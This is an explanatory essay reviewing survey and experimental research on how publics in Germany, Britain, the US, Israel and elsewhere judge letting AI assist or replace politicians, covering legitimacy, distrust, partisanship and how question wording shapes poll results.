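When the same person rates both AI assistance and delegation to AI, the contrast can exaggerate the difference between the ratings. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, avoided this by showing each participant only one arrangement. In April 2019 they recruited 572 people through a German panel of unpaid volunteers and had each one read about 250 words on the European Union's annual budget, then €160 billion.

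The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the last paragraph. In one, EU politicians decided the budget, as they do now. In another, AI-based systems decided it alone. In the third, AI systems suggested a budget and politicians then passed it. On the scale from advice to handover, this third version is a strong form of assistance. The researchers made clear that the two AI versions were hypothetical. All three groups saw the same pie chart of how the money would be spent.

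Participants then rated the process for each kind of legitimacy. For input legitimacy, they rated whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput legitimacy, they rated whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they rated whether the process would achieve the EU's goals, such as better protection of the environment, and whether they agreed with the decision. The table compares the versions involving AI with politicians deciding alone, in points on a five-point scale.

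| Kind of legitimacy | AI suggests, politicians pass | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput | no clear difference | −0.35 |
| Output: achieving the goals | no clear difference | −0.22 |
| Output: approving of the decision | no clear difference | −0.35 |

AI deciding alone scored worse than politicians on every measure. Starke and Lünich had expected the opposite for output, because people often think of algorithms as objective. Participants liked the decision less when AI made it, even though the spending was identical. This is a problem for people who would defend rule by AI on its results, because the public may give a good result less credit when a machine produces it.

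When AI only made suggestions, participants rated the process and the results about as highly as when politicians acted alone. However, they felt they had less of a say, even though the elected politicians still voted. Participants already felt they had little say under the EU's politicians, who scored only 1.90 out of 5 on input legitimacy.

The differences in the table are modest, but the true effect of full delegation may be larger. Participants who read that AI decided alone still gave the role of politicians an average rating of 2.63 out of 5, so many seem to have assumed that politicians remained involved. The sample was also more educated than the German population, and the experiment ran more than three years before ChatGPT, when most participants would have had little experience of talking to an AI.

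### How much weight AI should have

People may also want AI to influence a decision without controlling it. Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, ran three UK studies on how much weight AI should have in public decisions alongside politicians, citizens and human experts. Respondents wanted it to have considerably less weight than any of these groups. They preferred AI to give the humans input and advice rather than decide by itself, but they did not want to exclude it.

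Respondents thought AI added less to a decision's legitimacy than the humans did. They thought AI, like human experts, contributed more to the quality of results than to citizens' say or the fairness of the process. This fits with the German experiment, where involving AI reduced input legitimacy somewhat even when politicians made the final decision. People seem to see AI as they would a good economist, an unelected expert whom a minister should consult.

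Haesevoets and colleagues also found that people thought AI less suitable for ideologically charged decisions. This is a problem for proposals to let AI make long-run decisions, because many of those decisions are ideological. For example, an assembly writing a constitution has to settle how far property rights go and what place religion has in public life. Support for letting AI time traffic lights is very weak evidence of support for letting it settle those questions.

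### Reasons people give, and reasons researchers suggest

CIP reports that at least 45% of every demographic group it measured agreed with the explanation that the decision belongs to people because "we humans are the ones affected", whereas AI is not affected at all.

This objection would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a chatbot, because neither lives with the consequences of its decisions, however good they are. But as a general principle, it would also disqualify judges, who don't serve the sentences they hand down, and most people accept that judges should pass sentence. Being affected by decisions isn't enough to qualify someone to make them either, since dictators also live in the countries they govern badly.

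A judge also differs from a machine in that a higher court can overturn her rulings and someone can hold her to account. Starke and Lünich argue that citizens would not know whom to turn to when an algorithm's policy failed. Pickering and colleagues argue that decisions in parliament need a visible chain of people who are responsible to voters. If an AI system raises the pension age and the policy turns out badly, voters can't remove the system at the next election unless someone has given them that power. These are the researchers' own arguments, so they don't show how many respondents had accountability in mind.

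There is better evidence that people care about being able to challenge or change a decision. Pickering and colleagues describe a 2023 British experiment in which Horvath and others varied the features of AI systems that process permit applications. People were more supportive when a system was accurate and transparent and when applicants could easily appeal. Starke and Lünich similarly suggest that their participants accepted AI suggestions because politicians could modify or overrule them.

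If recourse matters this much, handover should be less popular than delegation, because the people affected could no longer appeal to anyone who could reverse it. None of these researchers tested that. The British statement about AI taking decisions for politicians, for example, left open whether parliament could later take the power back.

Support also depends on what people think democracy is for. A 2023 study by König, which Pickering and colleagues also describe, found that people who see democracy mainly as a way of getting good results were more supportive of AI in politics. Those who valued participation were more sceptical, especially about AI at higher levels of authority. A better AI would give the first group a reason to support it, but would not address the second group's concern about participation.

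### Would people accept a better AI?

People may refuse to let AI make decisions only because today's AI makes mistakes, and may accept its decisions once it stops. The best direct test of this, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, concerns jobs rather than government. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about AI in a sample of 940 occupations. Participants rated each occupation assigned to them twice, once for AI as it was in 2025 and once for an AI that did the job better and more cheaply than humans.

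Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Friis and Riley call the resistance that disappeared performance-based. They call the rest principle-based if the objections "persist regardless of capability", in the words of *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces their abstract. People became willing to automate occupations such as clerks and transportation planners. They still opposed automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however good the AI was.

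This is strong evidence that people often drop their objections when they believe the AI is better. It may overstate the effect, because a participant who rates the same job twice, the second time with a better machine, can easily guess that the researchers expect a higher score. The list of off-limits occupations is less certain than the overall shift, because the 23,570 ratings average only about 25 per occupation, and a share based on 25 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

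Even in this survey, assistance was far more popular than automation. Poznań University of Economics and Business's *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94% to 96% of respondents endorsed AI as a tool to support human work. Fraud examiner was one of the occupations that people objected to automating even though the AI was capable of the work. Yet most of Pew's respondents had wanted AI to help look for financial crimes. People can want AI to help find fraud and still want a human to decide who committed it.

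An AI that outperformed humans in all 940 occupations would be close to a superintelligence. But participants considered one job at a time, so a person who would accept a better AI planner and a better AI clerk has not agreed to one system that does everything. Making laws also differs from most jobs because lawmakers bind people who never chose to deal with them, whereas a customer who dislikes an automated checkout can go to another shop.

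The evidence on government supports the reply less. In Pickering and colleagues' survey, belief in AI's benefits was only weakly associated with support for delegation. Moving from the lowest to the highest answer on whether AI has many benefits added about 1.4 points to British support for assistance, but only about 0.5 to support for delegation. In Japan the figures were about 1.1 and 0.4. People who come to think better of AI may therefore mostly want more of its advice. In CIP's survey, where participants had to assume that AI was more accurate, about two thirds still ruled out letting it make the rules.

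Improvements in AI have so far changed public opinion slowly. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 how AI compares with people at various tasks. The share who thought AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as people rather than better. Americans still believed AI did worse than people on every task Gallup asked about in both years.

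Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of US adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72%, according to Rutgers. Overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Both groups had access to much the same AI, so its performance can't explain why their confidence moved in opposite directions. The change from a Democratic to a Republican president during this period may explain more of the difference.

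These trends don't rule out a larger change later. Many people have not noticed how much AI has improved and may react differently once it is obviously better than their doctor or their MP. People also come to accept in practice things they reject in surveys, particularly if the change is gradual. CIP suspects that attitudes to AI assistance and delegation may change over time, and warns that letting AI decide could become the default.

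Better performance would not remove every objection, however, and it could strengthen the one about recourse. A minister can overrule today's AI with some confidence because she or her advisers can often see where it went wrong. If a superintelligence recommended a constitution that no human could fully assess, she would have no good way of telling a mistake from an insight she had missed. She would also find it harder to justify overruling the system the more often it had been right before.

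## Distrust of politicians and other explanations of support

Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, which sponsored the Rasmussen poll, thinks young voters would accept rule by AI because institutions have failed them. In the institute's press release, he says they see institutions as already so broken and corrupt that they wonder, "how could it get any worse if we were to put AI in charge?" The Collective Intelligence Project similarly says that citizens around the world are losing trust in governments and placing it in chatbots instead.

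### What has to be true for distrust to explain support

For distrust to explain support for rule by AI, many people must distrust their institutions, and they must be the same people who favour rule by AI. They must also believe that AI lacks whatever they dislike in politicians, or they would distrust it too. Finally, the distrust must cause the support. If being young makes people both cynical about politics and keen on AI, for example, restoring their trust in government would not change their view of AI.

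Distrust is well documented. *New poll* (Selker, 2026) reports that only 13% of Americans aged 18 to 29 thought their country was heading in the right direction, and about a third believed elections would be fair.

It is much harder to show that people who distrust politicians are the ones who want AI in charge. Rasmussen told every respondent that many Americans were unhappy with their institutions, so its poll cannot show how people would have answered without being told this. The results by ideology also fit poorly with Kendal's explanation to The Washington Times that conservatives supported AI rule because they are more cynical about institutions. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time. If anger at the government were the main cause, liberals should have supported AI rule more than conservatives did, but their support was about half as high.

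The results by race fit his explanation better. According to Rasmussen Reports, 50% of Hispanic and 46% of black voters under 40 would let AI determine people's rights, compared with 29% of white voters. People whose families have had bad experiences with courts and police might think they have less to lose. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing each person's trust in institutions with their view of AI.

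### Comparing each person's trust and support

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, made that comparison with 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 from an online panel. They read a short description of AI and some of its uses outside politics. König asked them to consider that the technology would probably become more advanced, but he did not describe a superintelligence. They then rated six uses of AI from 1 to 5:

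- routine administrative tasks
- complex administrative tasks
- informing political decisions, for example in ministries
- assisting members of parliament
- taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take
- standing as a candidate in elections

Only routine administration scored above the midpoint on average. König combined the six answers into three pairs, covering administration, assistance and replacing politicians. Ten percent of respondents scored 3 or more on replacing politicians.

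König measured discontent with a question on how well democracy works, questions about trust in five institutions, and five statements on how badly politicians represent citizens. Of these three measures, only dissatisfaction with democracy was associated with support for replacing politicians when he held the other traits constant, and the association was weak. Distrust of institutions had a similar association when he analysed it without the other two measures. He concludes that people are very unlikely to call for AI to rescue them if politics gets worse.

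In some places trust and acceptance go together, as in Pickering and colleagues' Japanese results. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries in which enthusiasm for AI decision-making was highest among business and government executives (47%) and lowest among manufacturing and service workers (35%). Executives presumably have less reason than most people to feel that institutions have failed them.

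Distrust can make people oppose AI in government, because the government would choose and run the system. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 1,198 people considered AI in tax, welfare and bail decisions. Their average trust in government was 3.01 out of 7, and 49% of their answers favoured less government use of AI, while 19% favoured more.

Views of AI can also change trust in politics. Labroots (2026) describes an experiment in which people who learned that AI would replace jobs then trusted political institutions less. Where distrust and opinions about AI are associated, the opinions may therefore be causing the distrust.

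### When the other side is in power

The best evidence for a narrower kind of distrust comes from an experiment in *Ad Machina*, by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel. In summer 2024 they asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the base interest rate, after telling some of them which president had appointed Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump appointed Powell and Joe Biden reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully link him to either party.

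People were more willing to let AI set the rate when they heard that a president from the other party had appointed the official who sets it. In an earlier summary, DiGiuseppe and colleagues reported a difference of 35% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. If answers followed a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it. Because people were randomly assigned what they heard, this is good evidence that disliking whoever holds a job makes people more willing to give the job to AI.

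Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, found a similar pattern in Israel. They surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023, during mass protests against the right-wing government's plan to weaken the courts. Support for AI in government decisions averaged 3.14 out of 6 among centrists and left-wingers and 2.85 among right-wingers. This gap was small given how differently the two camps felt about the government. Warmth towards it averaged 12 out of 100 among centrists and left-wingers and 49 among right-wingers. Within each camp, warmth towards the government did not predict support for AI after controlling for the study's other measures.

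Feeling powerless predicted support among centrists and left-wingers, but not clearly on the right. Among centrists and left-wingers, moving from the highest to the lowest answer on whether a citizen can influence decisions was associated with about 0.4 points more support. Gur and colleagues acknowledge that the Israeli survey cannot separate left-wing views from being in opposition. American liberals were also in opposition in 2025, but they were less keen on AI rule than conservatives were.

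Support that comes from disliking the people in power would be a poor basis for a long-run decision. A voter who wants AI to decide because her opponents are in government may change her mind when her own party wins, but that would be too late if the handover had already happened.

### What people think democracy is for

König also asked his German respondents what kind of democracy they wanted. He compared support for liberal democracy with support for four other conceptions, and people could partly agree with several. The table shows how support for each conception was associated with support for AI replacing politicians.

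| Conception | Main idea | Support for replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | People disagree, and must be able to keep contesting decisions | Lower |
| Populist | Politics should directly carry out the true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts should use their knowledge to find the best decisions | No association |
| Majoritarian-relativist | All preferences are equally valid, and government should follow them closely | Higher |
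| Post-democratic | Citizens should leave professional politicians to get on with governing | Higher |

The association was strongest for liberal democracy. People who value argument would plausibly object to an AI system that ends it. The populist result is weaker evidence against the distrust explanation than it may seem, because König deliberately left hostility to elites out of his measure of populism. His populists were people who wanted the popular will carried out directly, and an AI system might fail to do that, just as a politician might.

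People who wanted a government that makes the wisest decision were less clearly in favour of AI than people who wanted one that gives citizens what they ask for. This is surprising, because technocracy is government by experts and a superintelligence would be more expert than any human. König suggests that supporters of expert rule have human experts in mind. His measure of technocratic views was not very reliable, and one of its three questions was weakly associated with support when he used it alone. Even so, someone who argues for AI rule on the grounds of its wisdom may be appealing to the wrong audience.

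Research on human experts gives another reason to expect only a weak link between distrust of politicians and support for AI decision-making. König cites Bertsou and Caramani's finding that citizens of nine European democracies rated government by experts above the midpoint on average, but only 6.5% in Germany to 19% in Greece had a strongly technocratic outlook. Another study by Bertsou found that people wanted experts to design and carry out policies but not to make the decisions. People similarly prefer AI advice to AI decisions, so some of the resistance to AI may be resistance to any unelected decision-maker.

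Political scientists use the term "stealth democracy" to describe a wish for government without visible politics. Stealth democrats dislike party arguments and compromises and would rather not take part in politics. They would leave decisions to capable people who are not seeking personal gain. This attitude seems well suited to rule by AI, since an AI has no career to protect and could govern without partisan debate.

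In studies that König cites, about a quarter to a third of Finns and more than a third of people in Spain and the UK were stealth democrats. Yet nearly four in five of Pickering and colleagues' British respondents gave delegation the lowest possible score. Unless stealth democrats have become much rarer since the 2013 British study, many of them must have rejected AI rule outright.

König's post-democratic conception covers one part of stealth democracy, the wish to leave politics to others. That wish was associated with support for AI rule, but another part of stealth democracy, the belief that politicians represent people badly, was not. People who already leave decisions to politicians may find it easy to leave them to a machine instead. *Adopting AI* (2023) proposes something similar for everyday tasks, suggesting that people who already let someone else drive them may be readier to let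 AI drive them.

These attitudes explain only a little of the support for replacing politicians with AI. König's full set of traits accounted for 16% of the variation in that support. The same traits accounted for 41% of the variation in support for AI in administration and 35% for assistance, mostly because people who were optimistic about AI in general supported both. König measured views on democracy and views on AI at the same time, so either could have shaped the other, although he thinks views on democracy usually form earlier. He calculated that bias would have to account for about 45% of the association between post-democratic views and support to overturn that result.

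### Why people in less democratic countries accept AI more

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared 47 countries using an online survey of 48,340 adults from late 2024 and early 2025. The survey asked about AI in use at the time rather than superintelligence, and about AI in general rather than AI that governs. For each country, Kiss and Rosa-García took the average answer and related it to the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy score, which runs from 0 to 10. They estimated

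average attitude = *a* + *b* × democracy score + controls + error,

where *b* is the difference in attitude associated with one more point of democracy. The controls were national income and the respondents' age, sex, education and knowledge of AI.

| Attitude | *b* without controls | *b* with all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the use of AI | −0.133 | −0.046 |
| Considering AI trustworthy | −0.173 | −0.068 |
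| Trusting AI | −0.179 | −0.044, not distinguishable from zero |

A country with a democracy score five points higher scored about 0.7 points lower on acceptance without controls, but only about 0.2 points lower with them. Most of the raw difference was therefore associated with other differences between the countries. Kiss and Rosa-García also had a small sample for the analysis with controls, which estimated the effects of 11 factors from 47 countries.

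They suggest that people who live under secretive governments get used to unexplained decisions, learn to defer to authority, or come to defend the system they live in. Any of these might make an opaque AI easier to accept, but they did not measure whether any of these three things had happened.

Corruption is another possible explanation. Gur and colleagues cite research by Castelo showing that people in more corrupt countries are more supportive of AI in decision-making. Less democratic countries are often more corrupt, so people there might accept AI because they expect that a machine won't ask for a bribe. The correlation would then be evidence of distrust, whereas Kiss and Rosa-García's suggestions make it evidence of deference. A study they describe, by Pham and others, points towards deference. Among 4,004 people in eight European countries, those in flawed democracies trusted government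 more and were more positive about AI.

Survey methods may also explain some of the difference. Online panels in poorer countries may overrepresent urban and well-educated people. In an authoritarian state, some respondents may hide their doubts about a technology that the government promotes.

AI could have weakened democracy, rather than democracy affecting acceptance of AI. Kiss and Rosa-García tested this well by repeating their analysis with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and found much the same pattern. They also got similar results after excluding China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, where acceptance was unusual. Neither check rules out corruption or some other cause that was already present in 2017.

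Even if authoritarian government does increase acceptance of AI rule, comparing countries would not show which people within a country want it. Acceptance could be higher because dissidents hope that AI will restrain officials, or because loyal citizens trust the officials who would run it. National averages would look the same in both cases.

### Trusting a chatbot and distrusting its owner

People's general opinion of AI predicted their support for AI in politics better than their discontent did. König found that optimism about AI was by far the strongest predictor of support for administrative use and assistance. Optimism was also associated with support for replacing politicians, but less than half as strongly. He thinks good experiences with commercial AI may therefore make people more willing to accept it in government.

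More use doesn't necessarily bring more trust, however. In Morning Consult's spring 2026 polling, AI was the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories, and trust in it was falling as use rose (Laughlin 2026, *AI Trust Report 2026*).

People may be thinking of different things when they answer these questions. The Collective Intelligence Project found that 55% of its participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies, so at least 21%, and possibly many more, trusted chatbots without trusting AI companies. This can be reasonable in private life, where a person can check a chatbot's recipe by cooking it and can switch to another chatbot if the first gets worse.

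Suppose a town lets a chatbot decide which school each child attends, and parents like the results. The company that runs the chatbot then changes the model, and some children have to switch schools although nobody in the town voted for the change. Parents who trusted the chatbot have, in practice, delegated the decision to a company they may distrust. They could avoid this only if someone else controlled the system, or if the town could inspect and refuse each change.

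Some respondents may picture an AI system that nobody owns. Rasmussen asked about "an advanced AI system" without naming an owner, which lets people imagine it as neutral. DiGiuseppe and colleagues argue that people in a divided country may see AI as less partisan than an official. That impression could disappear once respondents heard that the other party had chosen the system or that a billionaire they disliked owned it.

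A handover would make the owner's choices matter for much longer. Even if a company later lost control of its superintelligence, the aims it had trained into the system could keep shaping a country's laws.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The evidence is weakest for the most popular explanation of individual support, general distrust of institutions. There is better evidence that people favor AI when their political opponents hold power, and that views on democracy and optimism about AI affect support. None of these explains much of the support for replacing politicians, and none has been tested on attitudes toward a superintelligence.

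An experiment could compare them directly. Researchers could describe one decision, such as setting the pension age, and randomly tell respondents that one of these would make it:

- politicians from the respondent's own party
- politicians from the opposing party
- a commission of independent human experts
- an AI system that the current government controls
- an AI system that a private company controls
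- an AI system that an independent public body controls

If people want to avoid being governed by their opponents, both the experts and the independently controlled AI should get more support when the alternative is the opposing party. If they want government without visible politics, they should prefer both even to their own party. If they trust AI itself, the AI should get more support than the experts, and changing its owner should make little difference. Asking separately about decisions parliament could and could not reverse would show whether any of this support extends to an irreversible handover.

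Interviewing the same people before and after a change of government would also help. If partisan dislike drives support for AI, that support should rise among the losing side and fall among the winning side within months. Views about what democracy is for should change much more slowly, and so should the support that depends on them.

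## How question wording and comparison change the answers

Some of the disagreement between polls comes from differences in their questions. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by the way a question or proposal is presented, not by its substance. Researchers measure framing effects by randomly assigning people different versions of a question or text and comparing their answers.

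Four recent experiments tested whether framing changes what people say about AI. People answered differently when they compared AI with humans or read about its risks. Calling a problem urgent had no detectable effect, and describing AI in human terms had little or none. All four concerned AI that governments or companies already use or could soon use, not superintelligence.

### Comparing AI with people

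Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues surveyed more than 11,000 people from YouGov's online panels in eight European countries. They asked respondents how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the hiring decision, and how likely if human recruiters did. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first. Each person's first answer serves as a baseline, because nothing in the survey had yet prompted a comparison.

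People who had just thought about AI worried more about human recruiters than people who had not, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. People who had just thought about human recruiters also worried less about discrimination by AI. Stoeckel warns in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* that someone who wants the public to accept an AI system could therefore talk about human failings instead of showing that the system is fair.

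He thinks the comparison makes people notice human bias, but the results could also arise if a second answer tends to drift towards the first. Suppose people rate their worry about AI at 6 out of 10 and their worry about recruiters at 4 when asked about each first. The rating for recruiters might rise to 4.5 after the AI question, and the rating for AI might fall to 5.5 after the question about recruiters, without anyone thinking harder about human bias. A third group that first rated an unrelated worry, such as being burgled, would help to tell the two explanations apart.

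The researchers preregistered the experiment by recording their plans before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have picked out a chance result. But the university's two press releases give the direction of the effects without their size. With about 5,500 people in each group, a difference of roughly 2 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance, so the effects could be real but too small to matter much in a poll.

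People can also worry less about AI without wanting it to decide. A job applicant might think recruiters are as biased as machines and still prefer a recruiter, because she can argue with a person.

### More trust and less control

The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* drew its ideas from principal-agent theory, which deals with what happens when someone gives a task to an agent she cannot fully watch. Each of the 1,198 British participants read three short scenarios, one each about tax, welfare and bail. For each scenario, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. In one, officials did the work, as they do now. In another, AI did routine parts of it and brought benefits such as greater efficiency. The other three versions described the same benefits and added a paragraph about one risk:

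- Dependency: the government relies too heavily on AI and loses the human ability to do the work.
- Contestability: people may not be able to fully challenge what the AI decides.
- Assessability: people can't easily see how the AI reaches its decisions or what it does with their data.

After each scenario, participants rated how much they trusted the government and how much they felt a loss of control, for example to "anonymous forces" making decisions about their lives. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

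| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | about 4.50 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | lower than with officials | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, hard to contest | lower than with officials | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, hard to assess | lower than with officials | 5.43 |

Reading only about the benefits of AI in government made people trust the government more but feel less in control. Someone can expect a faster tax refund and still dislike not knowing who or what approved it. A pollster's conclusion about whether AI in government is good for democracy would therefore depend on whether they asked only about trust or only about control.

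A single paragraph about a risk outweighed the benefits for most participants. After reading it, between 66% and 71% wanted the state to use less AI, depending on the risk. After reading only about benefits, 23% wanted the state to use even more.

Of the material in the four experiments, the dependency paragraph came closest to testing a handover, because it described a government that could no longer easily take the work back from AI. It clearly made people feel less in control. However, descriptions of the three risks had almost the same effect, so participants may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general rather than to irreversibility. The experiments also asked only about administrative tasks, not about decisions such as writing a constitution.

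The experiment also had no version describing the risks of human officials, such as backlogs or prejudice. Given what Stoeckel's team found, describing those risks might have made AI look better again. The experiment shows that people respond to AI's risks when they read about them, but it doesn't show whether they would respond less to a fair list of the risks of both AI and human officials.

The researchers predict a "failure by success", in which people first support AI for its efficiency and then withdraw that support as they notice the risks. Their result is consistent with this, but they made participants notice the risks by having them spend at least 30 seconds on each scenario. People who encounter the same risks gradually, while enjoying the faster service, might not react as strongly.

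### Calling the problem a security threat

Governments often justify unusual measures by presenting a problem as a threat to national security. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) tested whether this framing also makes people more willing to accept AI in policy decisions. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in July and August 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine disrupted Germany's gas supply.

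Participants read about 250 words on how the authorities would choose sites for wind turbines. Some read that an AI system proposed the sites, using data that included how well local people would accept them, and others read that a citizens' council did. Human officials gave the final approval in both cases, so the AI assisted with the decision rather than making it. Half of the participants in each group also read a statement by Robert Habeck, then the economics minister, who described energy as a weapon in an economic conflict.

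The security message had no statistically significant effect on how legitimate people found either process or on how the AI compared with the council. This held for people's say in the decision, the fairness of the process, the likely results and approval of the decision.

The null result may mean that the message had no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Given the margins of error, the message could have improved the AI's standing against the council by at most about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, which makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

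Participants did notice the message. Those who read it rated the role of a security threat at 3.3 to 3.4 out of 5, compared with about 2.8 among those who did not. The 2.8 is already near the middle of the scale, probably because the energy crisis was in the news every day, so the experiment compared considerable urgency with somewhat greater urgency. Lünich and colleagues also point out that urgency might push people in opposite directions, since some may want whatever works fastest while others may want a person they can hold responsible because so much is at stake. If both groups reacted, the average might not change.

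The AI scored 0.23 points lower than the citizens' council on giving people a say. Such councils are unusually good at making people feel included, so the gap doesn't isolate AI's effect on legitimacy. The AI might have done better in a comparison with an ordinary planning office.

Lünich and colleagues raise another possible wording effect. In a representative German survey they cite, only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. Yet participants in their own wind experiment found a process in which AI proposed the sites about as fair and effective as one in which citizens did. Lünich and colleagues suggest that people are more sceptical of AI in politics in general than of a specific use. Alternatively, people who hear "AI in political decisions" may imagine AI having the final say, which officials kept in the experiment, so the survey may have measured attitudes to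 delegation rather than to the kind of assistance the experiment tested.

### Describing AI in human terms

Some critics worry that describing AI with words such as "thinks" and "decides" makes it seem more capable than it is. If so, poll questions about an AI that "decides" might get different answers from questions about software that produces a result.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it. They recruited Americans through Prolific, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of edited articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the systems that recommend films and products. For each technology, the researchers wrote one version in human terms and one without them. For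 example, they wrote that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the other.

The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI and whether AI is good for society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured little or no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will become as good as human teachers.

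To check that reading could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These people came to see AI's effect on society much more negatively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views had changed than if they had not (a ratio called a Bayes factor). Confidence in safety testing also fell, but the team asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain part of the drop. Even after these articles, the evidence on whether people had become more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive.

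The comparison between the two styles has a small flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 7 out of 9 on questions about the articles. Among people who read about language models, this removed 38 of the 200 whose articles avoided human terms and 25 of the 200 whose articles used them. The difference could be chance, but the remaining groups may not be quite comparable. The experiment also covered only one sitting, and years of reading about machines that think could have an effect that an hour of reading does not.

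Still, this result counts against explaining the polls by word choice alone. Rasmussen asked about giving "authority" to an AI system, and although people normally use that word for humans and institutions, there is little reason to think it raised or lowered support by itself. The question's description of what the AI would do probably mattered more.

### The Heartland questions, clause by clause

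Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025) gives the full wording of the poll the Heartland Institute sponsored. In that poll, 41% supported the policy they were asked about, but the question was long, and its clauses probably pushed people in different directions.

It begins by saying that advances in AI and data collection are "causing some to suggest that AI take a more influential role in society". This tells respondents that other people already hold the view, which may make it easier to agree. None of the four experiments tested a sentence like this, so the effect is only plausible. The mention of data collection might even have put some people off.

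Next, respondents read that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials, agencies and politicians. In Stoeckel's survey experiment, thinking about human failings made people worry less about AI, which suggests that this statement increases support for AI. But he asked about hiring, and about worry rather than support, so his result doesn't show how large the effect is.

Rasmussen did not add that many Americans are also unhappy with AI, although other polls show that they are. The British experiment suggests this omission mattered. A sentence about what happens when nobody can challenge the system might have lowered support considerably.

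The condition "If AI continues to improve" probably raised support. In Friis and Riley's survey about jobs, people accepted automation in far more occupations when told that AI did the work better than humans. But about two thirds of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants ruled out letting AI make society's rules, even when told to assume that it was more accurate. A vague promise of improvement may therefore raise support for AI in government less than it raises support for automating jobs.

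The proposal was to "take power away from most human lawmakers", wording that probably lowered support by making the loss of control explicit. Asking whether AI should "handle most policy decisions" would probably have produced a higher figure.

Respondents could only support the proposal, oppose it or say they were not sure, so someone fed up with Congress had no other remedy to choose. If the poll had also offered term limits or a citizens' assembly, some of the 41% might have preferred those. Support for a ban on superintelligence similarly depends on the alternative in the question.

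The question about rights has a different problem. It describes many Americans as dissatisfied with "the U.S. Constitution and the Supreme Court", although plenty of people revere the Constitution and dislike the Court. It then proposes giving AI the authority to "determine" people's rights without specifying whether the AI would add rights or remove them. A gun owner and a gun control campaigner could both say yes because each assumes the AI would agree with them.

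The question about war proposed giving the AI control of the largest militaries, with the "express purpose" of reducing war deaths. A respondent who reads quickly may mistake that purpose for a result, and opposing the proposal can then feel like accepting more deaths. The war proposal still had the lowest support of the three, at 35%, but it was also the most drastic, and its support might have been even lower without the purpose clause.

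The war question also opens by mentioning conflicts that "continue to rage", including the war in Ukraine. The German wind experiment gives little reason to think that this reminder raised support. However, AI only proposed turbine sites in that experiment, and people may react differently to urgency when AI would command armies.

The order of the questions could also have mattered. Rasmussen listed questions about Donald Trump's job performance and the respondent's 2024 vote just before the AI questions. DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that people were more willing to let AI set interest rates when the other party had appointed the official in charge. Thinking about Trump could therefore have made his opponents more favourable to AI, although liberals were the group least in favour of each of the three proposals.

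Rasmussen could have measured several of these effects cheaply, without interviewing anyone else. It could have left out the sentence about unhappy Americans for a random half of its 1,496 respondents, and a difference of about 5 percentage points between the halves would have been distinguishable from chance. In the same poll, it could have dropped the purpose clause for a separately drawn random half.

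### Your data, your interests and no "don't know"

The proposal that 51% of Europeans supported in a survey by IE University's Center for the Governance of Change combined several ideas in one sentence. It began with "reducing the number of national parliamentarians", which many people would like whether or not an algorithm took the empty seats. In September 2020, four months before the survey, about 70% of Italian voters approved cutting their own parliament from 945 elected members to 600. Some of the 59% of Italians who supported IE's proposal may have done so because they wanted fewer politicians. Asking about the cut and the algorithm separately would have shown how many.

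Support may have been lower because the algorithm would "have access to your data". In the same survey, 41% of Europeans opposed facial recognition in their daily lives because they did not trust it or had privacy concerns.

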